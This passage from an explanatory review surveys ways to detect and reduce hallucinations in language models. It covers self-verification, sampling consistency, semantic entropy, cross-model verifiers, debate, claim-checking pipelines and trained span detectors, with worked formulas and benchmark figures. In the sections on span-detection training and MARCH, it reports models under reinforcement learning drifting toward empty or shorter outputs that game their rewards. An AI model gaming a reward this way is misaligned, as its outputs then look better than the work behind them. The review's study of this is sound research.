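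*Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns, however, that the method may confirm wrong answers in fields such as engineering, where information is detailed and changes often. The original experiments provide slight evidence of this. Llama with Chain-of-Verification scored higher overall than PerplexityAI, which searches for documents, but PerplexityAI did better on very rare facts.

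### Comparing several answers to the same question

Other checks send the model the same request many times and measure how much its answers agree, without asking it to judge its draft. Because a model picks its tokens partly at random, its answers will vary if it assigns similar probabilities to several different statements. If it has learned a fact well, it should give the same answer almost every time.

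*SelfCheckGPT*, by Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), checks each sentence of a passage against 20 more passages generated from the same request. In the most accurate version, a language model compares the sentence with each new passage and outputs "yes" if the passage supports it or "no" if it doesn't. Each "yes" counts as 0 and each "no" as 1, and the sentence's score is the average. If 15 of the 20 passages don't support a sentence, it scores 0.75 and is probably a hallucination.

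Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style articles, mostly about people, and human annotators labeled all 1,908 sentences. About 73% contained an error. The researchers scored each method's ranking of the sentences by the area under the precision–recall curve. A perfect ranking scores 100, and a random one scores the percentage of sentences being sought. For finding inaccurate sentences, random ranking scores 73, the best method based on GPT-3's own token probabilities scored 88, and SelfCheckGPT scored 93. For finding accurate sentences, the scores were 27, 54 and 67, respectively.

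Comparing each sentence with the opening paragraph of the actual Wikipedia article, instead of with the samples, raised the correlation with human ratings of whole passages from 0.78 to 0.86. The sampling version also requires a lot of computation. The articles averaged eight sentences, so checking one means generating 20 extra articles and making 160 judgments, although using four samples instead of 20 lowered the correlation only to 0.76.

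Agreement is harder to measure than it sounds, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) proposed grouping the answers by meaning first, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested the idea widely. The procedure has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question. Farquhar and colleagues used ten.
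2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. A language model or a smaller program trained to detect implication makes this judgment.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, a measure of how spread out the answers are.

In the simplest version, with p<sub>c</sub> as the share of answers in group c, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ p<sub>c</sub> ln p<sub>c</sub>

If all ten answers mean the same thing, H is 0. If they split evenly between two meanings, H is 0.69, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30. When entropy is high, the system treats the model as likely to make something up. For example, one model was asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes named the correct mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D.

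Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, including trivia, biology and arithmetic. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one (0.5 is chance). Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning. Errors in the grouping can cause false alarms. In one case, the program treated "1998" and "October 1, 1998" as different answers about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service.

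For longer text, the researchers split a biography into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers. These answers do not depend on the draft, so the method combines the sampling check with the central idea of Chain-of-Verification.

All of these checks miss errors that the model makes consistently. Suppose a model has learned the wrong date for an event, perhaps because the mistake is common in its training text, and gives that date 95% of the time. In about 60% of sets of ten samples, all ten will give the wrong date, so the entropy will be zero. Taking more samples doesn't help, because it only measures the same preference more precisely. The checks can also flag an answer that is more likely right than wrong. If a model gives the right date in six samples out of ten and the same wrong date in the other four, the entropy is 0.67, which may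 be high enough to flag the answer.

Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect only what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. They exclude errors learned from bad data. "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that," Sebastian Farquhar said in the University of Oxford's announcement (2024). In their survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) likewise report that checks based on uncertainty often fail when a model is confident and wrong, as the tests by Kim and colleagues also showed.

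### When revision pays

A sampling check produces a warning. Self-correction goes further and replaces the answer, so it can do damage as well as good. Whether it helps overall depends on three quantities:

- *a* is the accuracy of the first answers.
- *b* is the share of right answers that revision spoils.
- *f* is the share of wrong answers that revision fixes.

After revision, the right answers are those that were right and stayed right, plus those that were wrong and got fixed:

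new accuracy = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f

Revision can lower a model's accuracy even when it fixes wrong answers at three times the rate at which it spoils right ones. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and revision spoils 5% of the right answers and fixes 15% of the 200 wrong ones. The model loses 40 right answers and gains 30, so its accuracy falls from 80% to 79%.

Revision pays only if (1 − a)f is greater than ab, or

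f > ab / (1 − a)

In the example, f must exceed 0.20. This threshold rises steeply with the model's initial accuracy. With b still at 5%, revision must fix more than 5% of the errors if the model starts at 50% accuracy, 45% if it starts at 90%, and 95% if it starts at 95%. Above about 95.2%, revision would lower accuracy even if it fixed every error.

To fix an error, the model has to notice it and then find the right answer, so f is roughly the recall of the check multiplied by the share of detected errors that the model repairs. A recall of 50% and a repair rate of 30% would give the 15% in the example. On questions with a single correct answer, b is the check's false-positive rate if the model changes every answer it flags.

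This explains much of the early disagreement about self-correction. Some of the studies that reported large gains had used the answer key to stop revision as soon as an answer was correct. That sets b to zero, so accuracy can't fall. Huang and colleagues reran the procedure with and without the key on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The model wrote an answer, reviewed it, and answered again, for up to two rounds.

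| Model and test | First answer | Revised with the answer key | Revised twice without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Without the answer key, accuracy fell in every case. GPT-4 had little room to improve on GSM8K, where its initial accuracy was 95.5%. To break even, it would have had to correct wrong answers at 21 times the rate at which it spoiled right ones. The gains with the key are also less impressive than they look. On CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 fixed 57% of its errors, but random guessing would have fixed half. Each question has five options, so a model told that its answer was wrong could pick at random from the other four, then guess once more if that was wrong too.

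Huang and colleagues attribute GPT-3.5's sharp drop in accuracy on CommonSenseQA to the test's plausible wrong options and to a review prompt that encouraged the model to change its answer. The wording of that prompt matters. When they asked GPT-4 Turbo simply to verify its answer and explain, its accuracy on GSM8K fell only from 91.5% to 91.0%. But no prompt they tried improved accuracy.

### Which tasks and models gain

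More recent experiments have found both gains and losses. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) tested self-correction on 29 open models and expressed the formula above in terms of a "harm rate" and a "recovery rate". Always accepting the revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions), 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, which asks what causal conclusions follow from a set of correlations.

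In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) chose tasks on which they expected a second pass to help. One was SAT, which requires finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Others came from BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. With the results of the five models combined, self-correction improved the score on every benchmark.

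The table applies the formula to five cases from these two studies. The rates are calculated from the published counts and percentages.

| Model and test | First accuracy (a) | Right answers spoiled (b) | Fix rate needed | Wrong answers fixed (f) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 19.1% | 4.0% | 35.0% | +25.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 5.4% | 45.6% | 35.0% | −1.1 |
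| DeepSeek V3.1, Humanity's Last Exam | 13.5% | 63.0% | 9.8% | 17.3% | +6.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH (multiple choice) | 35.0% | 37.9% | 20.4% | 19.6% | −0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 0% | 0% | 73.7% | +17.9 |

The two Llama models fixed the same share of their errors. The smaller one changed right answers to wrong ones at more than three times the larger one's rate, but it started with so few right answers that its score still rose 25.5 points, while the larger one's score fell. The smaller model's starting score is suspiciously low, since Llama 2 70B, an older model, scored 62% on the same test in 2023. Zhang counted missing and unreadable answers as wrong, so some of the "corrections" may be answers that the model only finished or formatted properly on the second try.

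After re-checking its answers on Humanity's Last Exam, DeepSeek V3.1 lost 63% of those it had right, yet its overall accuracy rose. That looks more like guessing again than correcting mistakes, but the two can't be told apart from the change in accuracy alone.

On SAT, by contrast, Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed almost three-quarters of its errors and spoiled no correct answers. Across all five models, self-correction eliminated about 66% of the errors on average. Finding a solution to a logical formula can take a lot of searching, but checking one only requires substituting the values. The model can therefore tell a right answer from a wrong one much more reliably than it can produce a right one, which is what a low b and a high f require.

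Stav and colleagues looked for the same pattern across the problem types in BBEH. They had two language models rate how easily someone could verify an answer to each type. These ratings had a correlation of 0.65 with the average gain from self-correction, and ratings of how much reasoning a problem required had a correlation of 0.54. On problem types rated low on both, such as recommending a movie, self-correction brought little or no benefit and sometimes did harm.

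This is good evidence that the task matters, but it does not show that self-correction is the best use of the extra computation. Stav and colleagues compared a single answer with a procedure that calls the model two or three times, but they did not test a majority vote over independent answers from the same number of calls.

The wording of the instruction to reconsider also affects the result. Zhang gave 11 models the same first answers on BoolQ with five different instructions to reconsider. Average accuracy fell under all five, and it fell least under the neutral one. Instructions that pushed harder for a change made more answers wrong than they corrected. In the word game Codenames, Stav and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue about 99% of the time when asked to review it, and its score fell.

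If revision helps on some questions and hurts on others, a system could try to predict when to revise. Zhang trained small classifiers to make this decision from features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence. On BoolQ, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% with its first answers, 72.3% when it always revised, and 86.0% when a classifier decided. But on Corr2Cause, the classifier left Qwen3-Coder-30B at 56.1%, while always revising would have raised it to 83.7%. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the surviving records are not enough to confirm that the test data were independent for every model.

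*More Yap Less Meaning* (Igitkhanian and Arakelyan, 2026) tests whether small models can correct their errors when they don't have to detect them first. For each question it had answered wrongly, each of eight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters received its faulty reasoning and the correct answer, and had to write a hint that did not give the answer away. The model then tried again with the hint. Accuracy could not fall, because only wrong answers got a second attempt, but it rose by just 4.4 percentage points on average. Longer hints were associated with smaller gains, and many of them were repetitive or strayed from the problem.

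Igitkhanian and Arakelyan argue that a model that can't fix its reasoning even when it knows the answer is unlikely to fix it without the answer. Their argument is reasonable for models of this size, but writing a useful hint without revealing the answer is a separate skill, and the result does not extend to much larger models.

### A second model as the checker

A different model might catch mistakes that a model tends to approve in its own answers. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 37 open models of up to 72 billion parameters and nine sets of problems, including mathematics, logic puzzles, commonsense questions and factual recall. One model, the solver, answered a question, and another, the verifier, read the question and answer, reasoned step by step, and judged whether the answer was correct. The verifiers had no access to documents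 or the answer key.

The verifier does not rewrite anything in this design. If it rejects an answer, the solver tries again, and the process repeats until the verifier accepts one. The researchers measure the benefit as

verifier gain = precision − solver accuracy

Precision here is the share of accepted answers that are right. It depends on the solver's accuracy a and on the verifier's recall r and false-positive rate p:

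precision = a(1 − p) / [a(1 − p) + (1 − a)(1 − r)]

In the earlier example, the solver is right 80% of the time, and the checker catches 50% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones. Precision among accepted answers is then 0.76 / (0.76 + 0.10), or about 88%, a gain of 8 points. The same checker led to a one-point loss under forced revision, but it helps here because the system no longer relies on a poor repair.

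The 8 points are an upper limit, however. If the solver always gets the same 80% of the questions right and the other 20% wrong, new attempts change nothing, although the formula still predicts a gain. In practice the measure was a useful guide. Lu and colleagues ran the full procedure on 144 pairs of models, and the predicted gains tracked the actual ones more closely with ten attempts than with three.

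The researchers compared three arrangements: a model checking its own answers, those of another model in its family (as when a Llama 3 model checks a smaller one), or those of a model from a different family (as when a Qwen model checks a Llama model). Self-checking gave the smallest gains and checking across families the largest. Better solvers were more accurate verifiers overall, but they were also more likely to accept wrong answers that came from themselves or their own family.

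Additional training in reasoning widened the gap. It made Qwen models much better at solving problems and at checking other families, but it reduced the gains from checking themselves. One possible explanation is that these models already check their work. Lu and colleagues searched the solvers' output for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and found them in 96% of the answers by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A second round of checking has less left to find. (Training can also build in such checks deliberately.)

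The comparison is somewhat unfair to self-checking. When a strong model checks other families, it often checks weaker solvers, whose mistakes may be easier to spot than its own and which have more room to improve. On the other hand, the study may understate the value of an unrelated checker, because it treats DeepSeek as a separate family even though the four DeepSeek models it used are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further.

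Gains were also larger for mathematics, Sudoku and logical formulas than for factual recall, where a verifier needs essentially the same knowledge as the solver. Much hallucination is factual, so a second model's opinion is probably least useful where invented facts are the main concern.

### Correlated errors

A checker can catch an error only if it does not make the same one. Suppose two models each get 20 questions out of 100 wrong. If their errors were independent, the second would get only 4 of the first model's 20 missed questions wrong and could catch the other 16 errors. If they share 12 errors, it could catch at most 8, and if they fail on exactly the same questions in the same way, it could catch none. Both models are 80% accurate in all three cases, so accuracy alone does not show how useful one will be as a check on the other.

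Different models can share errors because they learn from overlapping text, including the same popular misconceptions, and because developers sometimes train one model on another's output. A copy of the same model differs only in its random choice of tokens, so it can catch an occasional mistake but not one that the model makes consistently.

Lu and colleagues looked for this effect by converting each written solution into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then comparing the lists to measure how similar two models' solutions were. The more similar the solver and verifier were, the more often the verifier accepted wrong answers, and across families the gain fell as similarity rose. A second measure, based on the probability the verifier assigned to the solver's text, showed the same pattern. The result is a correlation over 108 pairs drawn from 12 models, and similar models may also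 be alike in strength. Still, it is consistent with the explanation that a verifier tends to approve reasoning like its own.

This is a reason to pick a checker that differs from the solver, even if it is somewhat less accurate. If the solver gets 20 of 100 questions wrong, a checker that gets 30 wrong but shares only 6 of the solver's errors could catch the other 14. It would also dispute 24 of the solver's 80 right answers, so a person or another method has to settle the disagreements.

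### What debate adds

Debate is one way to try to settle disagreements. Several models, or several copies of one, answer a question, read each other's answers and arguments, and then answer again. This is meant to lead the models to accept sound arguments and reject faulty ones.

Huang and colleagues tested two rounds of debate among three copies of GPT-3.5 on all 1,319 problems in GSM8K. They compared debate with self-consistency, which takes a majority vote among independent answers. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time.

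| Number of responses | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5% | – |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% (one round) |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% (two rounds) |

Debate clearly beat a single answer and slightly beat a vote among three. But each round of debate uses three more responses, and using those for independent answers worked better. The second round added nothing. Huang and colleagues conclude that debate works mainly by producing a consensus, which the models reach by persuading one another instead of by counting votes. Because the models read one another's answers, their responses are also less independent, which weakens the main advantage of having several.

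The experiment tested only one 2023 model debating copies of itself about arithmetic, so it does not show how a debate between unrelated models would go, or whether it would help with disputed facts. Without outside evidence, the participants could still all repeat the same false statement, and the debate would then end in agreement, as a vote would.

Cross-examination, a related method, aims only to detect errors. One model questions another about its answer and looks for contradictions in the replies. Dhuliawala and colleagues cite a 2023 study, *LM vs LM*, in which cross-examination could outperform the model's own confidence scores at detecting hallucinations. Like sampling, it depends on the model being inconsistent when its answer is false.

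### What these checks could catch in the memo

The main errors in the invented memo about a clinical trial were a relapse count of 12 instead of 18, percentage points confused with percent, and a reference to a review that does not exist. The errors a re-check can find depend first on whether the trial report is still in the prompt.

A reviewer given only the memo can't discover the 18. It also can't recalculate the "20%" reduction, because the memo omits the relapse rate among untreated patients, but it might flag that the figure could mean either percentage points or a relative reduction.

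The model that wrote the memo usually still has the report, so it can recalculate the reduction. The confusion of units is therefore the error it is most likely to catch. But if it fixed only that error, the memo would still overstate the benefit.

To catch the misread count, we can show the model the report without the memo and ask a question in the style of Chain-of-Verification, such as "How many treated patients relapsed?" This makes the model read the report again. A general request to look for mistakes works less well because the memo's "12" is in the prompt, and the model may repeat it. If the 12 was a random slip and we ask the question several times, most of the answers will be 18. If the table's layout leads the model to the wrong cell every time, all the answers will be 12, and a model from another family has a better chance of reading the table correctly.

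The system can ask the model in several separate prompts who wrote the invented review and where it appeared. Conflicting answers would be a strong sign that the model made the review up. But a model can produce the same plausible author and journal every time, so consistent answers wouldn't show whether the review exists.

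## Checking claims against documents and search results

Finding out whether the review in the memo exists takes evidence from outside the model. The usual way to bring in such evidence is a pipeline with five steps:

1. Split the answer into claims.
2. Rewrite each claim so that a reader can understand it by itself.
3. Find evidence, in a supplied document or through a search.
4. Decide whether the evidence supports the claim.
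5. Label the claim supported, contradicted or undecided.

The sentence "She won it again in 1911, this time alone", from a biography of Marie Curie, is impossible to look up as it stands. The first two steps turn it into three claims: Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1911, she had won one before, and she did not share the 1911 prize. A checker can now search for each claim separately, and one can be wrong while the others are right.

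The last label applies to claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts, unless the answer had to be based on a supplied document. In that case, such claims count as failures.

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) is one of three early systems that established most of this design. It splits model-written biographies into short statements, each with one piece of information, and compares them with Wikipedia. The score is the share of statements that Wikipedia supports, so 30 supported statements out of 40 give 75%. This replaced a single verdict on a whole passage, which could mix true and false statements.

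*FacTool*, by Chern, Chern and colleagues (2023), extended the procedure beyond encyclopedic facts by choosing tools to suit the type of claim. It searched the web to check general knowledge, ran programs to check code and arithmetic, and looked up references in an academic search engine.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024) introduced SAFE in *Long-form factuality in large language models*. SAFE rewrites claims in a separate step and checks them with Google Search instead of a fixed reference work. A language model writes a query, reads the results, decides what to search for next, and then gives a verdict. On about 16,000 claims, SAFE agreed with human annotators 72% of the time. When the researchers re-examined 100 disagreements, they found SAFE was right in 76. They changed the scoring because an answer containing only one claim that is easy to get right gets a perfect FActScore. Their measure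 also depends on how many supported facts an answer provides.

### How errors enter the pipeline

If splitting a sentence loses part of it, that part goes unchecked, and the sentence will pass if the lost part was the only false one. In *CLATTER*, Eliav, Cattan and colleagues (2025) looked for splitting errors by reading the reasoning of two models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview, as they split and checked 40 claims each. Each model lost some of the content of two or three claims, and 2–4% of the resulting pieces did not follow from the original claim.

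Large pieces of a claim are hard to match with a single passage, but splitting a claim into very small pieces increases the risk of dropping or inventing information. The two models produced about three pieces per claim, while a prompt designed only for splitting produced about 4.5.

A piece of an answer can also lose context that the checker needs. *MARCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives its system an example of this problem. An answer states that 50 people will take the bar exam in Beijing in 2025. If the checker is asked only "How many people will take the bar exam in 2025?", the right answer may be a national figure, and the checker will then reject a correct claim.

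A checker that misses the relevant passage in a supplied document wrongly flags a sound claim as unsupported. If it misses the evidence in an open search, the claim remains undecided. A poor match can do more harm if it seems to support the claim, as when the search returns a page about another person with the same name. The source itself may also be false, like the planted reports on bixonimania.

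When a sentence passes only if all its pieces pass, the chance of wrongly rejecting it grows with the number of pieces. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 3% of sound pieces, and its mistakes are independent. It will reject a sound sentence with five pieces about 14% of the time (1 − 0.97<sup>5</sup>), and one with ten pieces about 26% of the time.

### What reasoning adds to the judgment

Comparing a claim with a source often takes inference. The source may give a start date and an end date where the claim gives a duration, or describe someone by title where the claim uses a name. CLATTER is a set of instructions that guides a model through this comparison in one chain of reasoning. The model splits the claim into pieces, looks for a passage that supports or contradicts each piece, and labels the piece supported, contradicted or neutral. The claim counts as supported only if every piece is.

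One example is the claim that charity can be wrong when done with the wrong intentions or when it perpetuates dependency. The model found that the source supported the part about dependency but neither supported nor contradicted the part about intentions, so it rejected the whole claim.

Eliav and colleagues compared these instructions with a plain request to judge whether the claim was consistent with the source. They used three datasets of model-written text: claims to verify against a source, long answers based on retrieved passages, and summaries of dialogues. The instructions raised the accuracy of four reasoning models by an average of 3.76 percentage points, and that of four standard models by about half as much. The accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini, for instance, rose from 73.2% to 80.2% on the first dataset.

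Individual models varied a good deal around the average. All four standard models got worse on the dialogue summaries, one of them by 7.2 points. Among the reasoning models, much of the gain came from QwQ and DeepSeek-R1, which started unusually low on those summaries. The two most accurate reasoning models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gained only 3.1 and 1.0 points.

The researchers added the instructions one at a time to find out which one mattered, using 100 examples from each dataset. The table gives accuracy averaged over all eight models, and the last column is calculated from the other three.

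| Instructions | Claims | Long answers | Dialogue summaries | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the claim | 71.00% | 82.62% | 68.75% | 74.1% |
| Also split it | 71.12% | 80.50% | 68.25% | 73.3% |
| Also separate "contradicted" from "neutral" | 73.12% | 79.50% | 72.25% | 75.0% |
| Also find evidence for each piece | 74.50% | 83.12% | 71.62% | 76.4% |

Splitting alone did not help. Results improved when the model also had to point to evidence and distinguish what the source contradicts from what it does not mention, both of which require rechecking the source. An examination of the models' reasoning supports this. The two models handled the evidence correctly for about 70% of the pieces without the instructions and 97–98% with them. Correct labels rose from 85% to 90% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 90% to 99% for QwQ. These samples are small, and the longer reasoning takes considerably more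 computation.

*RLSeek* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in models trained to detect hallucinations. The models' wrong verdicts were strongly associated with reasoning that did not quote the source or check the claim against it. The researchers then trained a detector to quote a relevant passage at every step, which improved its performance. Reasoning about whether a claim is plausible, without returning to the document, apparently helps little with this task.

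### Training a model to find the unsupported words

To correct an answer, an editor needs to know which parts are wrong, not just whether the answer contains an error. Su, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection*, trained models to reason about an answer and then list the words that its source does not support. They used RAGTruth, a collection of model-written summaries, answers and descriptions of data in which people have marked the hallucinated words.

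The score compares the characters that the detector marks with those that the annotators marked. Precision is the share of the detector's characters that the annotators also marked, and recall is the share of the annotators' characters that the detector found. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If people mark 40 characters and the detector marks 50, with 30 in common, precision is 60%, recall is 75% and F1 is about 67%.

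Before training, the researchers tested whether reasoning helped ordinary models with this task. With a single attempt, it did not help Qwen2.5-7B and helped Qwen3-8B only a little. When they sampled up to 100 attempts and kept the best, reasoning led to much better results. Gekhman and colleagues found a similar effect in factual recall, where reasoning produced correct answers that rarely appeared without it. Reinforcement learning is a natural way to make such rare correct answers common.

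In the training, the model makes several attempts at the same example, and each attempt earns its F1 score as a reward. If the text contains no hallucination and the model lists none, the reward is 1. The training then calculates how far each attempt is above or below its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. An empty list earns the full reward on every text without hallucinations, while a list of hallucinated words earns it only if it matches the annotators' list exactly. Empty lists were therefore safer, and the model produced them more often as training went on, so precision stayed high and recall fell.

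Halving the reward for a correct empty list would not fix this, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change. Rewards of 1 and 0 give the same advantages as rewards of 0.5 and 0. Su and colleagues therefore halved the advantages for all texts without hallucinations. With this change, the 7-billion-parameter model's average recall was 51.2% rather than 47.3%, and its F1 was 55.9 rather than 54.2.

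Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SOPO*, added a teacher. When the model's attempt scores badly, a larger model comments on the faulty steps and asks a guiding question without giving the answer away, and the model tries again. Attempts that need more turns earn less, so that the model learns to manage without hints. This is their comparison on RAGTruth, with the three tasks combined:

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
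|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 30.7 | 71.1 | 42.9 |
| o3 | 43.8 | 63.2 | 51.8 |
| Su and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model | 60.5 | 56.3 | 58.3 |
| LettuceDetect-Large | 64.9 | 54.0 | 58.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, no special training | 41.8 | 45.7 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on worked examples | 57.5 | 59.9 | 58.7 |
| The same, plus ordinary reinforcement learning | 66.4 | 55.1 | 60.2 |
| The same, plus SOPO instead | 67.3 | 59.8 | 63.3 |

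A specialized model with 4 billion parameters clearly beats GPT-5 at this task. Training on worked examples raised its F1 by 15.1 points, and reinforcement learning with SOPO added another 4.6. LettuceDetect-Large, a small classifier that labels each token without writing any reasoning, slightly outscored the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. GPT-5's low precision may come partly from drawing the boundaries of errors differently from the annotators, whose habits a trained detector can learn.

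SOPO helped the model locate hallucinated words, but it barely improved the model's ability to detect whether a response contained any hallucination. On that simpler task, Dong and colleagues report an F1 of 84.7 after training on worked examples and 84.8 after the additional SOPO training.

These methods require many texts in which people have marked the errors. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) avoids the need for these annotations by having one model write hallucinated answers for another to detect. The model writing the answers is usually small and cannot reliably mark which of its words are false, so the detector's reward depends only on whether its overall verdict is right.

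### Hiding the answer from the checker

A judge that reads the answer next to the source may be too ready to agree with it. Dhuliawala and colleagues met the same problem when their model answered verification questions with its draft in view. MARCH hides the answer from the checker and uses the resulting comparison to train the model. One model, Llama 3.1 8B in the main experiments, plays three roles:

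| Role | What it receives | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Solver | The user's question and the retrieved documents | An answer |
| Proposer | The Solver's answer | A question for each important number in the answer, paired with that number |
| Checker | The Proposer's questions and the documents | Its own number for each question, with the evidence, or "Cannot answer" |

The Checker never receives the Solver's answer or the numbers taken from it. It answers each question several times, and its most common reply is compared with the Solver's number. The reward is 0 if every number matches and −1 if any differs. Training adjusts the model in both its Solver and Checker roles, and needs no human labels or correct answers.

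Li and colleagues trained one version on biomedical questions and another on general ones. A larger model judged whether each version's responses were consistent with the documents. On RAGTruth and a second collection, FaithBench, the average share of consistent responses rose from 55.2% to 74.9% for the biomedical version and 75.2% for the general one. On FACTS Grounding, which tests answers based on long documents, it rose from 57.1% to 85.2% for the biomedical version and 80.1% for the general one.

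Training with the all-or-nothing reward gave an average of 61.3% over seven tests, compared with 55.5% for a reward proportional to the share of wrong numbers. Training the Checker as well as the Solver raised accuracy on questions that combine facts from several documents. On the other tests, the effect depended on the training questions. Training the Checker raised the biomedical version's scores on all three RAGTruth tasks and added 4.4 points on FACTS Grounding, but it barely changed the general version's RAGTruth scores and lowered its FACTS Grounding score by 3.5 points.

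The Checker never sees the Solver's answer in these comparisons, so they do not show how much of the improvement comes from hiding it. Dhuliawala and colleagues tested this more directly and found that hiding the draft brought a modest gain.

The reward also favors outputs that state less, since a number that never reaches the Checker can't cause a mismatch. The average number of questions fell during training, and fell further when the Checker was also trained. Telling the Proposer to write at least three questions largely stopped the decline. Scores improved on multi-document questions, which require a definite answer, and this suggests that saying less was not the main source of the gains.

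MARCH checks only numbers, so other claims go untested. One sample answer made seven points about a form of parkinsonism found in Guadeloupe, but the Proposer's five questions were all about percentages. None tested the statements about drug resistance, brain scans or a link with eating soursop. The answer also gave the frequency of one symptom as 52–59%, and the Proposer generated separate questions for the lower and upper ends of the range. The Checker found both figures in the documents, 52% for one group of patients and 59% for another, and confirmed them. Checking each figure separately could not reveal that the range combined two different groups.

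### Judging without a supplied source

In the tests described so far, the checker had the relevant document. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests checkers without it. One half of its benchmark, HaluCheck, covers text. In the main text test, a model reads a passage with no source attached, so it has to judge the facts from memory. The other half covers the records of AI agents and proved even harder.

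The researchers started with Wikipedia passages and with questions and answers from existing datasets, in English and Chinese. They had three large models introduce errors of three kinds: changing a number or date, adding an invented detail, and attributing something to the wrong person, place or organization. All three models then scored each altered passage, and the researchers kept only those whose scores were all high enough. When the researchers inspected samples of 100, about 98% of the alterations were valid.

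The errors range from obvious to subtle. An obvious example describes Red Axes, an Israeli music duo formed in 2010, as a Norwegian duo formed in 1985. A subtle example, about the song "There! I've Said It Again", changes one of the song's writers, moves its date from 1941 to 1942, shortens its run from 29 weeks to 28, and adds an invented citation to *Variety*.

The test gave 14 models a balanced set of 1,000 passages in each language. For each passage, a model could answer that it contained a hallucination, that it did not, or that the model was uncertain. An "uncertain" answer earned half a point, so a model that always gave it would score 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 84.35% in Chinese and 84.87% in English.

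The table shows English results for six of the models. The third column is the error rate among the definite verdicts, calculated from the published figures. The fourth is an F1 score for locating the errors, and the last is the share of correctly located errors that the model also corrected.

| Model | Accuracy | Uncertain | Definite verdicts that were wrong | Locating errors (F1) | Located errors corrected |
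|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 16.6% | 8.2% | 73.0 | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.5% | 0.9% | 18.2% | 60.1 | 72.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.1% | 8.5% | 25.8% | 47.0 | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.3% | 15.8% | 24.7% | 42.9 | 63.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 65.3% | 55.6% | 15.6% | 42.6 | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.8% | 0.3% | 46.2% | 25.4 | 15.0% |

The two Gemini models are about three points apart in accuracy, but Flash's definite verdicts were wrong more than twice as often as the other model's. GPT-5 Mini scored poorly on accuracy because it gave no definite verdict on more than half the passages, but the definite verdicts it did give were more reliable than those of GPT-5.4.

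Locating errors was harder than detecting that a passage contained any. GPT-5.4 scored 71.3% for accuracy but only 42.9 for locating errors. The correction scores are higher partly because they exclude errors the model failed to locate. A language model checked whether the words matched. It was stricter than a simple text-matching program, but the two methods ranked the 14 models similarly.

Artificial errors may differ from the ones that models make on their own, so Qiu and colleagues also ran the 14 models on 400 texts with natural hallucinations and their hallucination-free counterparts. The models' accuracy on these texts correlated with their accuracy on the texts with artificial errors at 0.95 in English and 0.87 in Chinese, so HaluCheck is at least a good guide to which models are better at detecting hallucinations.

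Fine-tuning was less dependable. After training on passages from HaluCheck, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B did better on other passages from it. On outside datasets, they improved on Chinese text but got worse on English text. The models had probably learned in part to recognize how HaluCheck's false passages were made.

A separate test used 500 passages in each language about people, places and events that do not exist. In English, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered "uncertain" 93% of the time, while Qwen3-8B labeled almost all of the passages hallucinated. With half credit for "uncertain", recall was 95.9% for Qwen3-8B and 53.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But every passage in this test was false, so a model that flags everything would score 100%. Qwen3-8B performed near chance on real subjects, so its high recall here is not evidence that it can recognize invented ones. "Uncertain" is a reasonable answer when a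 name is missing from a model's training data and the model can't look it up.

### Thinking compared with search

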